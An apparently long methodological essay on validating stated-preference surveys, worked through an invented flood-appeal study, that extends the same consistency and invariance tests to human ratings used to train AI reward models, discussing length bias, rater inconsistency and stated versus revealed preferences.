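Researchers should first write down who will use the answer and what they would do differently if it were higher or lower. How good the answer has to be depends on its use, because a treasurer who needs a forecast can tolerate different faults from a council choosing between schemes. If no plausible result would change what the users do, the survey isn't worth running.

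*Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2017) gives the fullest advice on the question itself, with 23 recommendations for surveys that inform public decisions. It recommends that a questionnaire describe the present situation, what would change and how the change would come about, and collect evidence that respondents understood and believed all three. The questionnaire should also state who pays, how much, how often and by what means, and whether payment is compulsory. The guidance advises against undefined words such as "high" and "low", and favours outcomes that people care about directly. For example, "families back in their homes by December" is a better description than "tonnes of plaster delivered", because few residents know what a tonne of plaster does for a family.

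### List what should matter

The researcher then lists which differences should change the answers and which should not. For the flood fund, the number of homes and the cost should matter, while the order of the questions should not. Some differences, such as how much the neighbours are giving, won't fit either list. A survey can measure their effect, but the result shouldn't count as a pass or a failure.

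The lists depend on how the value will be used. Gregory and colleagues suspect that people would value the repair of a damaged habitat differently if a careless company had caused the damage rather than nature. A researcher forecasting a public vote on the repair should include the effect of blame. But Gregory and colleagues point out that blame has no legal bearing on the size of the damages under the American pollution law they discuss, so a survey for a court has to exclude it.

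Before seeing the answers, the researcher should also add numbers to the lists, stating how strong a response to size would be adequate and how large an order effect the users could accept. Anyone who sets these standards afterward can pass or fail almost any survey.

### Listen to people answering

In a think-aloud interview, the respondent says whatever comes to mind while answering. The interviewer then asks her to describe the scheme in her own words, and listens for details she added, details she ignored and signs that she made up a number. Focus groups are good for finding out which words people use, but their members influence one another, a problem that one-to-one interviews avoid. Johnston and colleagues recommend a rough minimum of four to six focus groups for most surveys, and more if the good is unfamiliar. They also recommend a pilot survey where possible, with participants from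 the population the real survey will cover.

A small calculation helps in deciding how many interviews to hold. If a share $q$ of people misread the question, the chance of meeting at least one of them in $n$ interviews is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If 10% of people misread a question in the same way, five interviews have a 41% chance of including at least one of them, and 20 interviews have an 88% chance. These figures apply to each version of the question separately.

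### Ask again with one thing changed

The survey should repeat a question, reword it, change the order and change the size, with no more than one change in each comparison. Repeating and rewording work well with the same people, because the researcher can see who changed their answer. A gap of about two weeks is a reasonable compromise, since people may remember their answers after a day and change their minds after a year. Size and order are better tested on separate random groups.

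People sometimes contradict themselves even when nothing has changed, so the number of reversals means little until the researcher knows how many to expect from noise. Suppose that everyone has a settled view on a yes-or-no question but answers against it with probability $e$, through carelessness. A person switches between two identical questions if she slips exactly once, so the share who switch is

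$$r = 2e(1-e)$$

If 16% switch, $e$ is about 9%. A rewording that makes no difference should also lead about 16% to switch.

Two methods of asking may not be equally hard, in which case the researcher has to repeat each of them. If $r_1$ is the share who switch when they choose twice and $r_2$ the share who switch when they price twice, slips alone should make choices and prices conflict at a rate of

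$$r_{12} = \frac{1-\sqrt{(1-2r_1)(1-2r_2)}}{2}$$

With switching rates of 10% and 20%, this comes to about 15%. The casino bets produced far more reversals than that. The formula assumes that everyone is equally likely to make mistakes. If some people find choosing hard and others find pricing hard, noise can produce more conflicts than the formula predicts.

### How many people each check needs

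To detect a difference $d$ between the shares of two groups who say yes, a survey needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

people in each group, where $p$ is the average share. This gives an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the difference is real. For sums of money, the variance of the answers replaces $p(1-p)$, which can make the numbers very large. The answers in the bird survey had a standard deviation of about $180, so detecting a true difference of $8 would have taken about 8,000 people per group.

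Invariance checks need more people, because the aim is to show that a difference is small. A non-significant result does not show this, since a small survey can easily miss a large order effect. To rule out a difference of $d$ when the true difference is zero, the researcher should replace 16 in the formula with about 21.

| Check | Statistic | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Same question after two weeks** | Correlation between the two answers | 200 for a margin of ±0.07 around 0.7, or about twice as many for yes-or-no answers |
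| **Reworded question** | Switching rate compared with that for an unchanged question | 400 per group to detect 24% against 16% |
| **Different order** | Difference in the share who say yes | 820 per group to rule out 8 points |
| **Different size** | Difference or ratio between shares, or scope elasticity for sums | 400 per group to detect 10 points |
| **Real choice** | Forecast compared with the result among people whose data did not go into it | 1,000 for a margin of ±2 points around 12% |

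A sound survey that undergoes five independent checks, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has a 23% chance of failing at least one. The researcher should therefore decide beforehand which check matters most for the intended use.

For the real choice, some people should face the actual request without having seen the survey, in case answering the survey changes what people do. Researchers have to derive any correction, such as a cut-off for uncertain answers, from one part of the data and show that it works on another.

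### A flood appeal from start to verdict

In this invented study, a city plans a doorstep appeal in March that will ask every household for $20. The treasurer wants to know how many will give. The council must decide whether to promise repairs to 100 homes or 1,000. The 1,000-home campaign costs more to run, so the council will choose it only if it would attract at least 10% more donors.

The researchers hold twelve think-aloud interviews. In January, volunteers visit 1,600 randomly chosen households and ask whether the resident would give $20 if a collector called in March. Half hear about 100 homes and half about 1,000, and half of each group answer a question about a park first. Two weeks later the volunteers ask everyone again, still calling the scheme "Flood relief" for half the residents but now calling it "Rebuilding by the river" for the rest. In March, collectors call on these households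 and on 1,600 others that were not in the survey. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose everyone answers.

| Check | Result | 95% interval | Standard set beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Repeat** | Correlation of 0.68 | 0.63 to 0.73 | At least 0.6 |
| **Order** | 47% say yes with the park question last, 45% with it first | −3 to 7 points | Within 8 points |
| **Title** | 24% switch with the new title, 16% with the old one | 4 to 12 points | No detectable excess |
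| **Size** | 52% say yes to 1,000 homes, 40% to 100, a ratio of 1.30 | 1.17 to 1.45 | Ratio of at least 1.1 |
| **Real appeal** | 46% say yes, 11.5% give, a ratio of 4 | 3.5 to 4.6 | Ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 |

The survey fails on the title and on the real appeal. Under the new title, 192 of 800 residents switched their answers, 144 of them from yes to no. If these switches were slips, about as many would have gone the other way. When the volunteers asked afterwards what the money was for, 240 residents said it would pay for new houses beside the river. Of these, 90 had switched, nearly all to no. Of the other 560, 102 had switched (18%), close to the rate with the old title.

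This points to a bad question, but Johnston and colleagues warn that the valuation itself may affect answers to follow-up questions. A resident who has just said no may look for a reason. So the researchers try the new title on 800 fresh households and tell half of them that the fund will not build any new houses. Of the households told this, 45% say yes, compared with 34% of the rest. The misreading therefore explains most of the drop. The interviews missed it because they covered only the title "Flood relief". Twelve interviews about the other title would almost certainly have caught a misreading that 30% of people shared.

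In March, 184 of the 1,600 households outside the survey gave, which is a quarter of the share who had said they would. The surveyed households gave at nearly the same rate, so the survey seems to have had little effect on them. Their answers in January compare with what they did as follows:

| Answer in January | Gave | Did not give |
|---|---|---|
| **Yes** | 162 | 574 |
| **No** | 26 | 838 |

Assuming that everyone will do as they said gives the right forecast for 1,000 of these 1,600 households, or 63%. Assuming that nobody will give is right for 88%. The percentage of correct forecasts is therefore a poor statistic when few people act. The answers are still informative, since 22% of those who said yes gave, against 3% of those who said no. Collectors who visited only the households that said yes would meet 86% of the donors with 46% of the visits.

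The treasurer could try dividing the stated share by four. To test such a correction fairly, the researchers estimate it in half the city's neighbourhoods and check it in the other half. In the first half, 48% said yes and 98 of the 800 households outside the survey gave. In the second, 44% said yes, which implies 90 donors in 800 households, and 86 gave. The prediction was close, but most of its accuracy came from the small collection in the first half. The treasurer could have ignored the survey and expected another 98 donors, and the gap between 98 and 86 is well within chance.

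The survey is more useful to the council than the collection. Across all the households that collectors visited, 211 of 1,600 gave when the promise was 1,000 homes, and 161 of 1,600 gave when it was 100. The ratio is 1.31, with an interval from 1.08 to 1.59, so the larger promise might attract less than 10% more donors. The survey covered half as many households, but its interval is entirely above 1.1 because far more people say yes than give. To rely on the survey, the council must assume that residents overstate their giving by the same factor for both schemes. The March figures are consistent with that assumption but don't prove it. The council should run the larger campaign under the title "Flood relief", and the treasurer should base the forecast on the collection.

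### Helping people form a value

If most residents had admitted in the interviews that they had chosen their answers arbitrarily, a larger survey would only have measured those arbitrary answers more precisely. The city could then have given up or helped residents work out what they want.

For cases like this, Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, propose a "building code" that describes faults that can arise while people construct a preference and offers guidelines for reducing them, without prescribing what the preference should be. They add that the code should depend on whether the purpose is prediction or design. Nobody will help residents think when the collector calls in March, so helping them during the elicitation could easily spoil a forecast of the appeal. A council designing a flood scheme that residents will live with for decades has more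 reason to want their considered views.

Gregory and colleagues offer a detailed method. They object that the usual survey asks people to put a single sum on something with many aspects, which is too hard for most people. In one study of air quality that they cite, 35% of respondents refused to name a sum or said zero, although they valued the improvement strongly on other scales. In the same research, people offered about the same sum for better health, for better visibility and for all the improvements together, apparently because they assumed that one improvement would bring the others.

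Their alternative has four steps. The analyst first assembles three to ten groups of three to seven people, chosen to cover the range of opinion, and asks each what matters about the decision. Experts supply the facts, so the participants don't have to master the science. The groups then score the outcomes on each objective, usually from 0 to 100, and say how much the objectives matter relative to one another. The analyst combines the answers into a total,

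$$V = \sum_i w_i u_i$$

where $u_i$ is an option's score on objective $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight of that objective. Finally, the analyst varies the scores and weights to see which ones the result depends on.

Suppose a group of residents compares repairing homes with building a flood wall, using three objectives. They say that going from the worst to the best outcome matters twice as much for displaced families as for future flood damage, and four times as much for future flood damage as for the riverside path. These answers imply that it matters eight times as much for families as for the path, so the analyst asks whether the group agrees. If the group says five times, at least one of the three ratios must change, and the members discuss which.

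| Objective | Weight | Score for repairs | Score for wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Displaced families** | 8 | 90 | 10 |
| **Future flood damage** | 4 | 10 | 90 |
| **Riverside path** | 1 | 0 | 50 |
| **Weighted total** | | 760 | 490 |

If the group agrees that taking the path from 0 to 100 is worth $2 million, then 100 weighted points are worth $2 million. The repairs are then worth $15.2 million and the wall $9.8 million. With a weight of 5 for families, the repairs fall to $9.8 million and the wall to $9.2 million, and with a weight below about 4.6 the wall is worth more. This shows the group that the weight for families is the judgement to think hardest about. The dollar figures are less certain than the ranking because they all depend on the value placed on the path. Gregory and colleagues recommend finding several such conversions where possible.

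This method seems better suited to making a decision than to estimating what a whole city would pay. Fewer than 100 people take part, and the analyst picks them for their differences, so their average does not represent the public. Adding up the scores also makes sense only if the value of an outcome on one objective doesn't depend on the outcomes on the others. Gregory and colleagues expect the method to make people more sensitive to quantity, because someone asked to score both 2,000 and 4,000 dead fish is unlikely to give them the same score. But that is no more sensitivity than an internal scope test would show.

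### Whether the help supplies the answer

An analyst who helps people form a value may also supply it. Gregory and colleagues concede that every method, including their own, affects the values it elicits, but reply that theirs leaves a record others can scrutinize. A record helps critics find a bias but does not remove it. Martin Weber and colleagues found in 1988 that people give an objective more total weight when the analyst splits it into parts. An analyst who listed displaced children and displaced pensioners separately might therefore make the repairs look better. One remedy is to elicit the weights in more than one way and have people reconcile the results. *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* addresses this approach.

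How long the influence lasts also matters. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, asked 28 students to rate features of jobs, such as working in a cubicle, before they had seen any offers. The students then chose between two jobs. One paid $800 above the industry average and gave plenty of holiday, but came with a cubicle and a 35-minute commute. The other had a private office and an 18-minute commute, but paid $600 below average and gave little holiday. Right after choosing, the students rated the features again, and their ratings favoured the chosen job more strongly than before. A week later, the ratings had returned roughly to their original levels.

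A second experiment, with 82 students, used two pairs of jobs and a much shorter delay. Each feature could score from −5 to +5. For the second pair, the average lean towards the chosen job rose from 0.84 points to 1.56, and had fallen to 1.01 ten minutes later. The shift faded within 15 minutes in three of the four groups of choosers. It persisted among those who took the better-paid job in the first pair, and Simon and colleagues have no clear explanation for this.

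They conclude that such shifts have no lasting effect on preferences, which goes a little beyond their data. In the first experiment, the students also rated how important each aspect of a job was, on a scale from 0 to 8. Before the choice, the aspects on which the chosen job did well and those on which it did badly both averaged 5.7. The averages were 1.3 points apart after the choice and still 0.4 apart a week later. With only 28 students, the remaining gap could be due to chance or could be a real lasting effect.

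The results are some evidence that a single session won't permanently alter what people want. The shifts also amplified preferences the students already had and did not reverse them. But people's views may be at their most lopsided just as they finish deciding, so a city that helps residents form a value should ask them again a week later and use the later answer.

The experiments are less informative about help from an analyst. The students were choosing between imaginary jobs with nothing at stake, and the shift came from making a choice, not from anyone's guidance. Simon and colleagues expect longer-lasting effects when the features are new to people, as when first-time parents compare pushchairs, or when people keep going back over a decision. A flood fund is new to most residents. The city could test the effect of help by randomly assigning residents to two different forms of it and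 asking everyone again in private a week later. If the two groups still disagree, the help has probably supplied part of the answer. If they agree with each other but differ from residents who had no help, the considered answer is better supported, although both forms of help could share a bias.

### How this compares with the 2017 guidance

Much of the procedure above, including the pretests, the follow-up questions and the random order, follows the guidance by Johnston and colleagues, which the OECD describes as the most recent for stated-preference research. For public goods, Johnston and colleagues generally favour asking each person a single yes-or-no question, because that is the simplest way to make truthful answers the best strategy. Repeating the question two weeks later departs slightly from this advice, but it doesn't affect the first answer as long as residents don't know that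 another question is coming.

The larger difference is that Johnston and colleagues do not expect most studies to compare answers with real behaviour. They remark that if a true value were available, the survey might be unnecessary. This argument is fair for a remote wetland that nobody can pay to protect, but less convincing for a city that can send out collectors. In the flood study, the council learned something from the survey that the collection was too small to show. Where no real choice is possible, researchers can still test coherence, but they should not present a pass as evidence that people would pay.

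They also recommend judging a survey by the weight of the evidence rather than by any single test, so that one unlucky result doesn't discredit a good survey. They ask researchers to report their methods and results in full. But they note that economists have drawn opposite conclusions about validity from the same scope tests, so weighing the evidence does not by itself resolve much of the disagreement. It would help if researchers published their standards before collecting answers, including what result would lead them to reject the survey.

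## Whether people's judgements of AI responses pass the tests

The flood researchers could ask every resident the same question twice because they planned the survey themselves. AI developers can rarely do this with the human judgements they already have. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that in the most widely used datasets the same person rarely rates the same response twice, so nobody can check whether she would rate it the same way again. How much this matters depends on how inconsistent answers affect a reward model.

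### What a reward model learns from a comparison

A reward model gives each response a score, $r$. The usual formula, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model, turns the scores of two responses into the chance that a person will prefer the first:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. During training, developers adjust the model until the formula gives high probabilities to the choices people actually made. With enough comparisons, the learned difference approaches

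$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

where $P$ is now the share of people who chose A. Only differences between scores count, so the model cannot learn from comparisons alone whether both responses were bad.

Suppose A is a short, accurate reply and B is a longer, vaguer one. If people judged the two purely on their merits, 60% would choose A. The table shows what the model would learn in that case and in two others.

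| How people answer | Share choosing A | Learned lead of A over B |
|---|---|---|
| On the merits | 60% | 0.40 |
| Half on the merits, half by tossing a coin | 55% | 0.20 |
| On the merits, plus a pull of 0.9 towards the longer reply | 38% | −0.50 |

The coin tosses halve A's lead, so developers need about four times as many comparisons to be sure that it exists, but A still comes out ahead. The pull towards length puts B ahead instead, and more comparisons would only increase the model's confidence that B is better. The model will also favour longer responses among those it has never seen, because length is easy to detect in any text. When developers then train an AI system to score highly, it learns to write longer replies as if people valued length.

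In an October 2026 working paper, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu found a strong link between length and ratings in PRISM, a public dataset of conversations that people in 35 countries held with AI systems in late 2023. They analysed 29,347 ratings by 1,396 people. Up to four systems answered each person's opening message, and the person rated each answer from 1 to 100. Among answers to the same message, those one standard deviation longer were rated 5.56 points higher, after adjustment for other features and for which system wrote the answer. Relevance to the message had the second-strongest link, at 3.69 points.

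Some of this credit may be deserved, since a longer answer can contain more information. People in PRISM also rated longer answers as more factual and informative, but their ratings cannot show whether those answers actually contained more facts. A developer could test whether people respond to length or information by padding some answers with empty sentences and adding useful detail to others. People who prefer the padded answers to the originals are failing an invariance test, while those who prefer the added detail are responding to a relevant difference.

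### Rating the same thing twice

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for incoherent ratings in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. They distinguish four kinds of consistency. Three are forms of invariance, meaning that a person's answers stay the same when the question is asked at a different time (temporal consistency), worded differently (framing consistency) or shown with its options in a different order (order consistency). The fourth, cross-item consistency, means that a person's ratings of different items that involve the same value fit together.

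The experiments cover temporal consistency, framing consistency and a version of cross-item consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues take low temporal consistency as a sign of non-attitudes and low framing consistency as a sign of constructed preferences. They point out that such checks cannot detect differences in construal. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another comforting, and both may be perfectly consistent.

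To estimate how common inconsistency is, they used software to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. For the median rater, the share was 56% in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

Some of these figures probably overstate the problem. The PluriHarms ratings came from only seven pairs of requests, and four of those pairs differed in ways that the researchers expected to matter. In about 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases, the rater gave a clearly higher score to the request that they considered more harmful, as a rater who notices relevant differences should.

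The PRISM figures are harder to interpret. An appendix reports 43,933 pairs at the same level of similarity, instead of 683, and 55% of them are inconsistent. The rate is almost the same when the software requires an exact match instead of a loose resemblance. This is probably because people in PRISM rated several answers to the same message. If the larger count includes those ratings, many of the "inconsistent" pairs just show that someone liked one answer better than another. The 56% for the median rater may have the same flaw.

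Repeated ratings of identical answers give cleaner evidence. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a person rated an identical answer, from the same system to the same message, at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model.

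The researchers sorted these cases by hand. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as confusion about the task and one as a real but unsettled preference. The sample contains only inconsistent ratings, so it cannot be used to estimate how often people rate without having a view. The sorting also depended heavily on the topic. The researchers could not think of a plausible preference about a greeting, so they classified all 18 cases of small talk as non-attitudes. But people rated up to four answers to the same message, and a plain greeting may deserve a lower score beside a warmer one.

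No one in PluriHarms rated the same request twice, so the researchers compared ratings for three pairs of differently worded requests that they judged to be equivalent. Within these pairs, 71% of raters' scores differed by at most 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

| Request, in two wordings | Average ratings | Raters who moved more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Where executives of the bank Goldman Sachs studied | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
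| How to find weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| How to override a reactor's safety controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

In the last two rows, individuals' ratings changed to a similar degree, but the changes would affect a reward model very differently. For the app, the large changes almost cancelled out, so the average moved by only about one point. For the reactor, the average fell by 15 points, and one person rated the first wording at 100 and the second at 0. A model trained on these ratings would learn that the second wording is safer.

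This is an error only if the two reactor requests are equivalent, which one researcher decided they were. The first refers to ignoring alarms, and the second to maximising power output and suppressing automatic shutdown. An engineer would see the same danger in both, but someone who knows little about reactors could mistake the second for a question about efficiency. Her rating would then reflect a misunderstanding more than an unstable view of harm.

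The other four pairs are a test of sensitivity. In one, the first request is about how a school records and shares grades, and the second is about the personal details it keeps on its pupils. Across the four pairs, people rated the request that the researchers thought worse clearly higher 27% of the time, rated the two within 15 points of each other 65% of the time, and rated the milder request clearly higher 8% of the time. Ratings that put the milder request clearly higher are hard to defend, but those within 15 points may be quite reasonable, because a person can think two requests differ in harmfulness by 15 points or less.

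### Removing the least consistent raters

An obvious remedy is to drop raters who contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues report in their abstract that removing highly inconsistent raters from PluriHarms reverses the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests and moves the average rating by 13.2 points on the 100-point scale. The details of the analysis make both effects look smaller.

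Raters whose inconsistency was below the median gave ratings 13.19 points higher, on average, than those above it. If the two groups are the same size, dropping the less consistent one raises the overall average by half that gap, or about 6.6 points.

The researchers simulated panels of five raters and counted a request as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Panels of the more consistent raters disagreed with panels from the whole pool on 17 requests, and panels of the less consistent raters disagreed with them on 11. The published figure of 18.6% may combine these counts, because 28 requests would be 18.6% of about 150, while 17 would be 18.6% of only about 91. In that case, removing the inconsistent raters changed about 11% of the verdicts. Some of those verdicts could change whichever half of the raters was removed, because a small difference in ratings can move a borderline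 request across the threshold. A simulation that removed a random half would show how many.

The measure of inconsistency in this part of the study is also different. It does not use repeated or reworded requests. Three language models sorted the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and the researchers then calculated for each rater

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of her ratings within a theme}}{\text{variance of equally many of her ratings picked at random}}$$

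A ratio near 1 means that her ratings of requests on the same theme differ as much as her ratings of requests on unrelated themes. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

However, requests on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Two raters might score five requests about weapons, ranging from a question about medieval swords to instructions for a bomb. One gives them 90, 95, 95, 95 and 100 (a variance of 12.5), and the other gives them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 (a variance of 1,000). If random sets of each rater's ratings have a variance of about 1,000, the first rater has a ratio of about 0.01 and the second a ratio of about 1. The second would count as highly inconsistent even if she gave the same five ratings every week. She may be the better judge, since the first gives the question about swords almost the same rating as the instructions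 for a bomb. Like the respondent who answers "$20" to everything, the first rater passes by ignoring differences that should matter.

This flaw could produce much of the link between inconsistency and leniency. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency ratio and her average harm rating was −0.65, so removing the inconsistent raters would mostly remove lenient ones. A rater who scores nearly everything on a worrying theme as very harmful will have a higher average and a lower ratio than one who picks out the innocent requests.

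Error could also make raters look lenient. Guesses on a scale from 0 to 100 average about 50, so guessing lowers a rater's average if the requests are mostly harmful. But guesses would have to be very common to explain the whole 13-point gap. If careful raters averaged 70, about two-thirds of the other group's ratings would have to be guesses. The average inconsistency ratio was clearly below 1, which suggests that most raters were not answering at random.

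Age, education, income, politics and several psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency, so the filter would probably not exclude one demographic group. It could still exclude a minority opinion held by some people in every group. The ratio also varied more by theme than by person. In a statistical model of 97 raters, differences between themes accounted for about half of the variance that remained after the measured traits, while differences between people accounted for about 11%. Removing a person for her ratings on one theme may therefore discard good ratings on another.

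The evidence doesn't show that the removed ratings were mostly errors, and an AI system trained on the remaining ones would probably refuse more requests. A better filter would have raters judge the same request twice. If a lenient rater gives a request 20 and then 20 again two weeks later, she holds a minority view. If she gives it 20 and then 80, at least one of the ratings is unreliable. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters would produce a better reward model.

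### Asking again about moral choices

The best evidence on repeated judgements comes from a different task. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, such as years of life gained, time on the waiting list and number of dependent children. People answered 60 such questions per session, in up to five sessions over as much as two weeks. Six of the questions appeared twice in every session, with the features and patients in a random order to make people less likely to recognise the repeats.

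Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, an average of about 6% to 20% of answers differed from the person's usual choice, depending on the question. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would differ from their own most common answer only about 34% to 38% of the time, because in six to ten tosses one side usually comes up more often by chance. On the least consistent questions, people therefore differed from their usual choice more than half as often as they would have by guessing. These 404 people are probably more consistent than most, since they passed every attention check and kept coming back, while about 800 others who passed the checks did not complete three sessions.

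People changed their answers least often when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and more often when the features conflicted. They were less consistent on questions they took longer over, so haste cannot fully explain the inconsistency. People who weighed many features changed their answers more often than those who relied on a few.

Keswani and colleagues then fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session, to see whether the person's way of deciding had changed. Models agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were (a correlation of −0.12). Steady guessing would produce the same amount of disagreement however far apart the sessions were, as in Converse's surveys. The small decline suggests some real change as well as a good deal of noise.

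A reward model cannot distinguish a change in preference from random choice. Suppose one person always chooses patient A in the first week and patient B in the second, while another tosses a coin throughout. Each chooses A half the time, so the formula gives the two patients equal scores for both people. The first person's scores therefore don't describe her preference in either week.

Instability also made people harder to predict. The researchers trained a separate model on some of each person's choices and tested it on that person's other choices. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable in both their answers and their way of deciding than for people who were stable in both. For the unstable group, models also tended to become less accurate as time passed after training.

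Some participants came to rely on fewer features over the sessions. They may have worked out what mattered most to them or become tired, and their choices alone don't show which. No patient received a kidney because of these answers, and the participants were members of the public rather than doctors. The study shows how steady such judgements are, but not whether people would act on them.

### Stated priorities and the answers people reward

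Some AI services let users describe the qualities they want in a response, such as accuracy or creativity. PRISM can be used to check such descriptions, because participants said how important various qualities were to them before they rated any answers. If the descriptions are informative, people who say creativity is important should reward creative answers more than others do.

Chen and colleagues tested this for seven qualities, and the results depended on how they measured each quality. They first used features of the text, such as the number of numerals and capitalised words for "factual and informative". By these measures, a higher priority made almost no difference. The average effect was 0.09 rating points, which could easily be zero.

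They then calculated how creative, factual or safe other participants had found each AI system's answers, and tested whether people who cared about one of these qualities gave higher ratings to systems that others had rated highly on it. They did, with an average effect of 0.93 points. The effect disappeared when the researchers paired each priority with the wrong quality. Stated priorities therefore contain information, but about qualities as people perceive them, and counting capital letters does not capture what people mean by factual. Some of the contrast may also be due to reliability, because impressions of a whole system are averaged over many people and are therefore steadier than a measure of a single text.

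Participants' stated priorities were almost no help in predicting how much length influenced their judgements, which the survey had not asked about. Their comments after each conversation were more useful. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave less credit for length, and those who had asked for more detail gave more. The pattern held when the researchers counted only comments from earlier conversations. This resembles the birth-control study, in which specific questions predicted behaviour much better than general ones. The pattern also suggests that length is partly a matter of taste, so a single score for everybody would leave out real differences between people.

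Asking people to explain their choices would not have revealed the influence of length. The reasons they gave closely followed their impressions of the chosen answer, such as how helpful it seemed, and had little connection with how long it was.

Personal information added very little to predictions of individual choices. A model with no information about a participant's own tastes ordered 65.8% of pairs of answers correctly. Adding stated priorities did not detectably improve this figure. Adding comments about length and similar matters raised it by 0.13 percentage points, while using a better general model raised it by 1.11. People differed consistently in how much they rewarded length, but the typical participant had only six conversations, too few to measure this taste well.

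The study is a weak correspondence test because the outcome in all of these tests was another rating in the same dataset. Someone who is impressed by long answers when she rates them may never read one to the end when she needs help, and nothing in PRISM would show this.

### Two choices against a written instruction

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, asked whether an AI system predicts people better from a description of their preferences or from examples of their choices. The outcome had money attached, but the choices were between lotteries, not AI responses. In the study, 267 adults in the United States each made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, wrote instructions for an AI system that would choose on their behalf, and then made 13 new choices themselves.

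The researchers used two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. They gave one copy the person's first 13 choices and the other her instructions, and each copy predicted her new choices. One decision determined her bonus. It had a one in four chance of coming from her own new choices and otherwise came from an AI system's choices for her, so she also had a reason to write good instructions.

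| Information given to the AI system | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Two choices between easy pairs | 68% |
| Written instructions | 71% |
| All 13 earlier choices | 74% |

Two choices were enough to match the written instructions if they came from difficult pairs or from pairs designed to reveal unusual attitudes to risk. Two easy choices were not enough, presumably because almost everyone makes the same ones. All 13 choices did better than the instructions by a statistically clear but small margin, about 0.4 of a question in 13. Ellis and Huang had also excluded six people whose instructions were useless, which favoured the instructions somewhat.

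The weakness was in what people wrote, not in written language itself. Instructions that Claude wrote from a person's 13 choices predicted 73% of her new choices, though they were more than six times as long as the ones people wrote. Someone may recognize what she likes but be unable to put it into words, which is a failure at the last of Fischhoff's four tasks.

The experiment also connects the two tests, because people whose answers were less coherent were harder to predict, especially from their own instructions. Some of the lottery pairs checked whether people broke the standard theory of choice under risk. For example, a person might take a certain prize over an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, so under the theory her preference should stay the same.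 For each such reversal, predictions from instructions were 4.1 percentage points less accurate, and predictions from choices were 2.6 points less accurate.

Few people seemed to know which method worked better for them. When they had to choose between sending the AI system their instructions or their earlier choices, 56% of those for whom the method made a difference chose the better one, which is not reliably better than chance.

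The result may not carry over to AI responses. The earlier choices resembled the later ones in almost every respect, including the kind of lottery and the day, which favours prediction from choices. Prediction is harder for a reward model, because developers train it on brief comparisons, often made by people who didn't ask the question, and apply it to people who did.

None of these studies checks people's judgements of AI responses against how they later use those responses. A city could run such a test by recruiting residents who are about to apply for a flood repair grant, showing them two AI-written guides and asking which they prefer. It could then send them both guides and record which one they use to fill in the form. If most prefer the longer guide but use the shorter one, their stated preferences did not measure what they want when they need help.

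### Forcing a choice

People comparing two AI responses often can't answer "neither" or "it depends", and research on language models shows how much this can matter. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 language models to choose between values such as truthfulness and privacy, first in the abstract and then in described dilemmas. They call the abstract answers stated and the dilemma answers revealed, although neither had real consequences. When the models had to pick a side in both, how closely the two rankings of values matched varied widely between models. Allowing "equal" or "it depends" in the abstract questions, and leaving those answers out of the ranking, improved the match. For one large model from Meta, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when the researchers also allowed such answers in the dilemmas, many models gave them so often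 that few choices remained to rank, and the correlation fell to around zero or below. A gap between what a language model endorses and what it chooses can therefore depend largely on which answers are allowed. The study involved no human raters, but developers could run the same check on theirs by offering a random half of them an "equal" option and comparing the results.

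## What an AI system should learn from answers that fail

Suppose the city compares its two AI-written guides to the flood repair grant and finds that most residents say they prefer the longer one but use the shorter one to fill in the form. The developer now has good reason to doubt her thousands of comparisons that favour length. She has four options, each of which has defenders: give the doubtful answers less weight, estimate the effect of length and subtract it, ask residents for their reasons, or stop relying on comparisons to decide how the system should behave.

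### Counting some answers for less

Weighting works best when people are all looking for the same correct answer and some are better at finding it. Suppose several people judge independently which guide states the income limit correctly, and one of them errs with probability $e$. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed in 1982 that the group is right most often if her vote has a weight of

$$\ln\frac{1-e}{e}$$

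Someone who errs 10% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, someone who errs 40% of the time gets 0.4, and someone who answers by tossing a coin gets zero. The developer keeps everyone's answers but relies mainly on those from the most accurate people.

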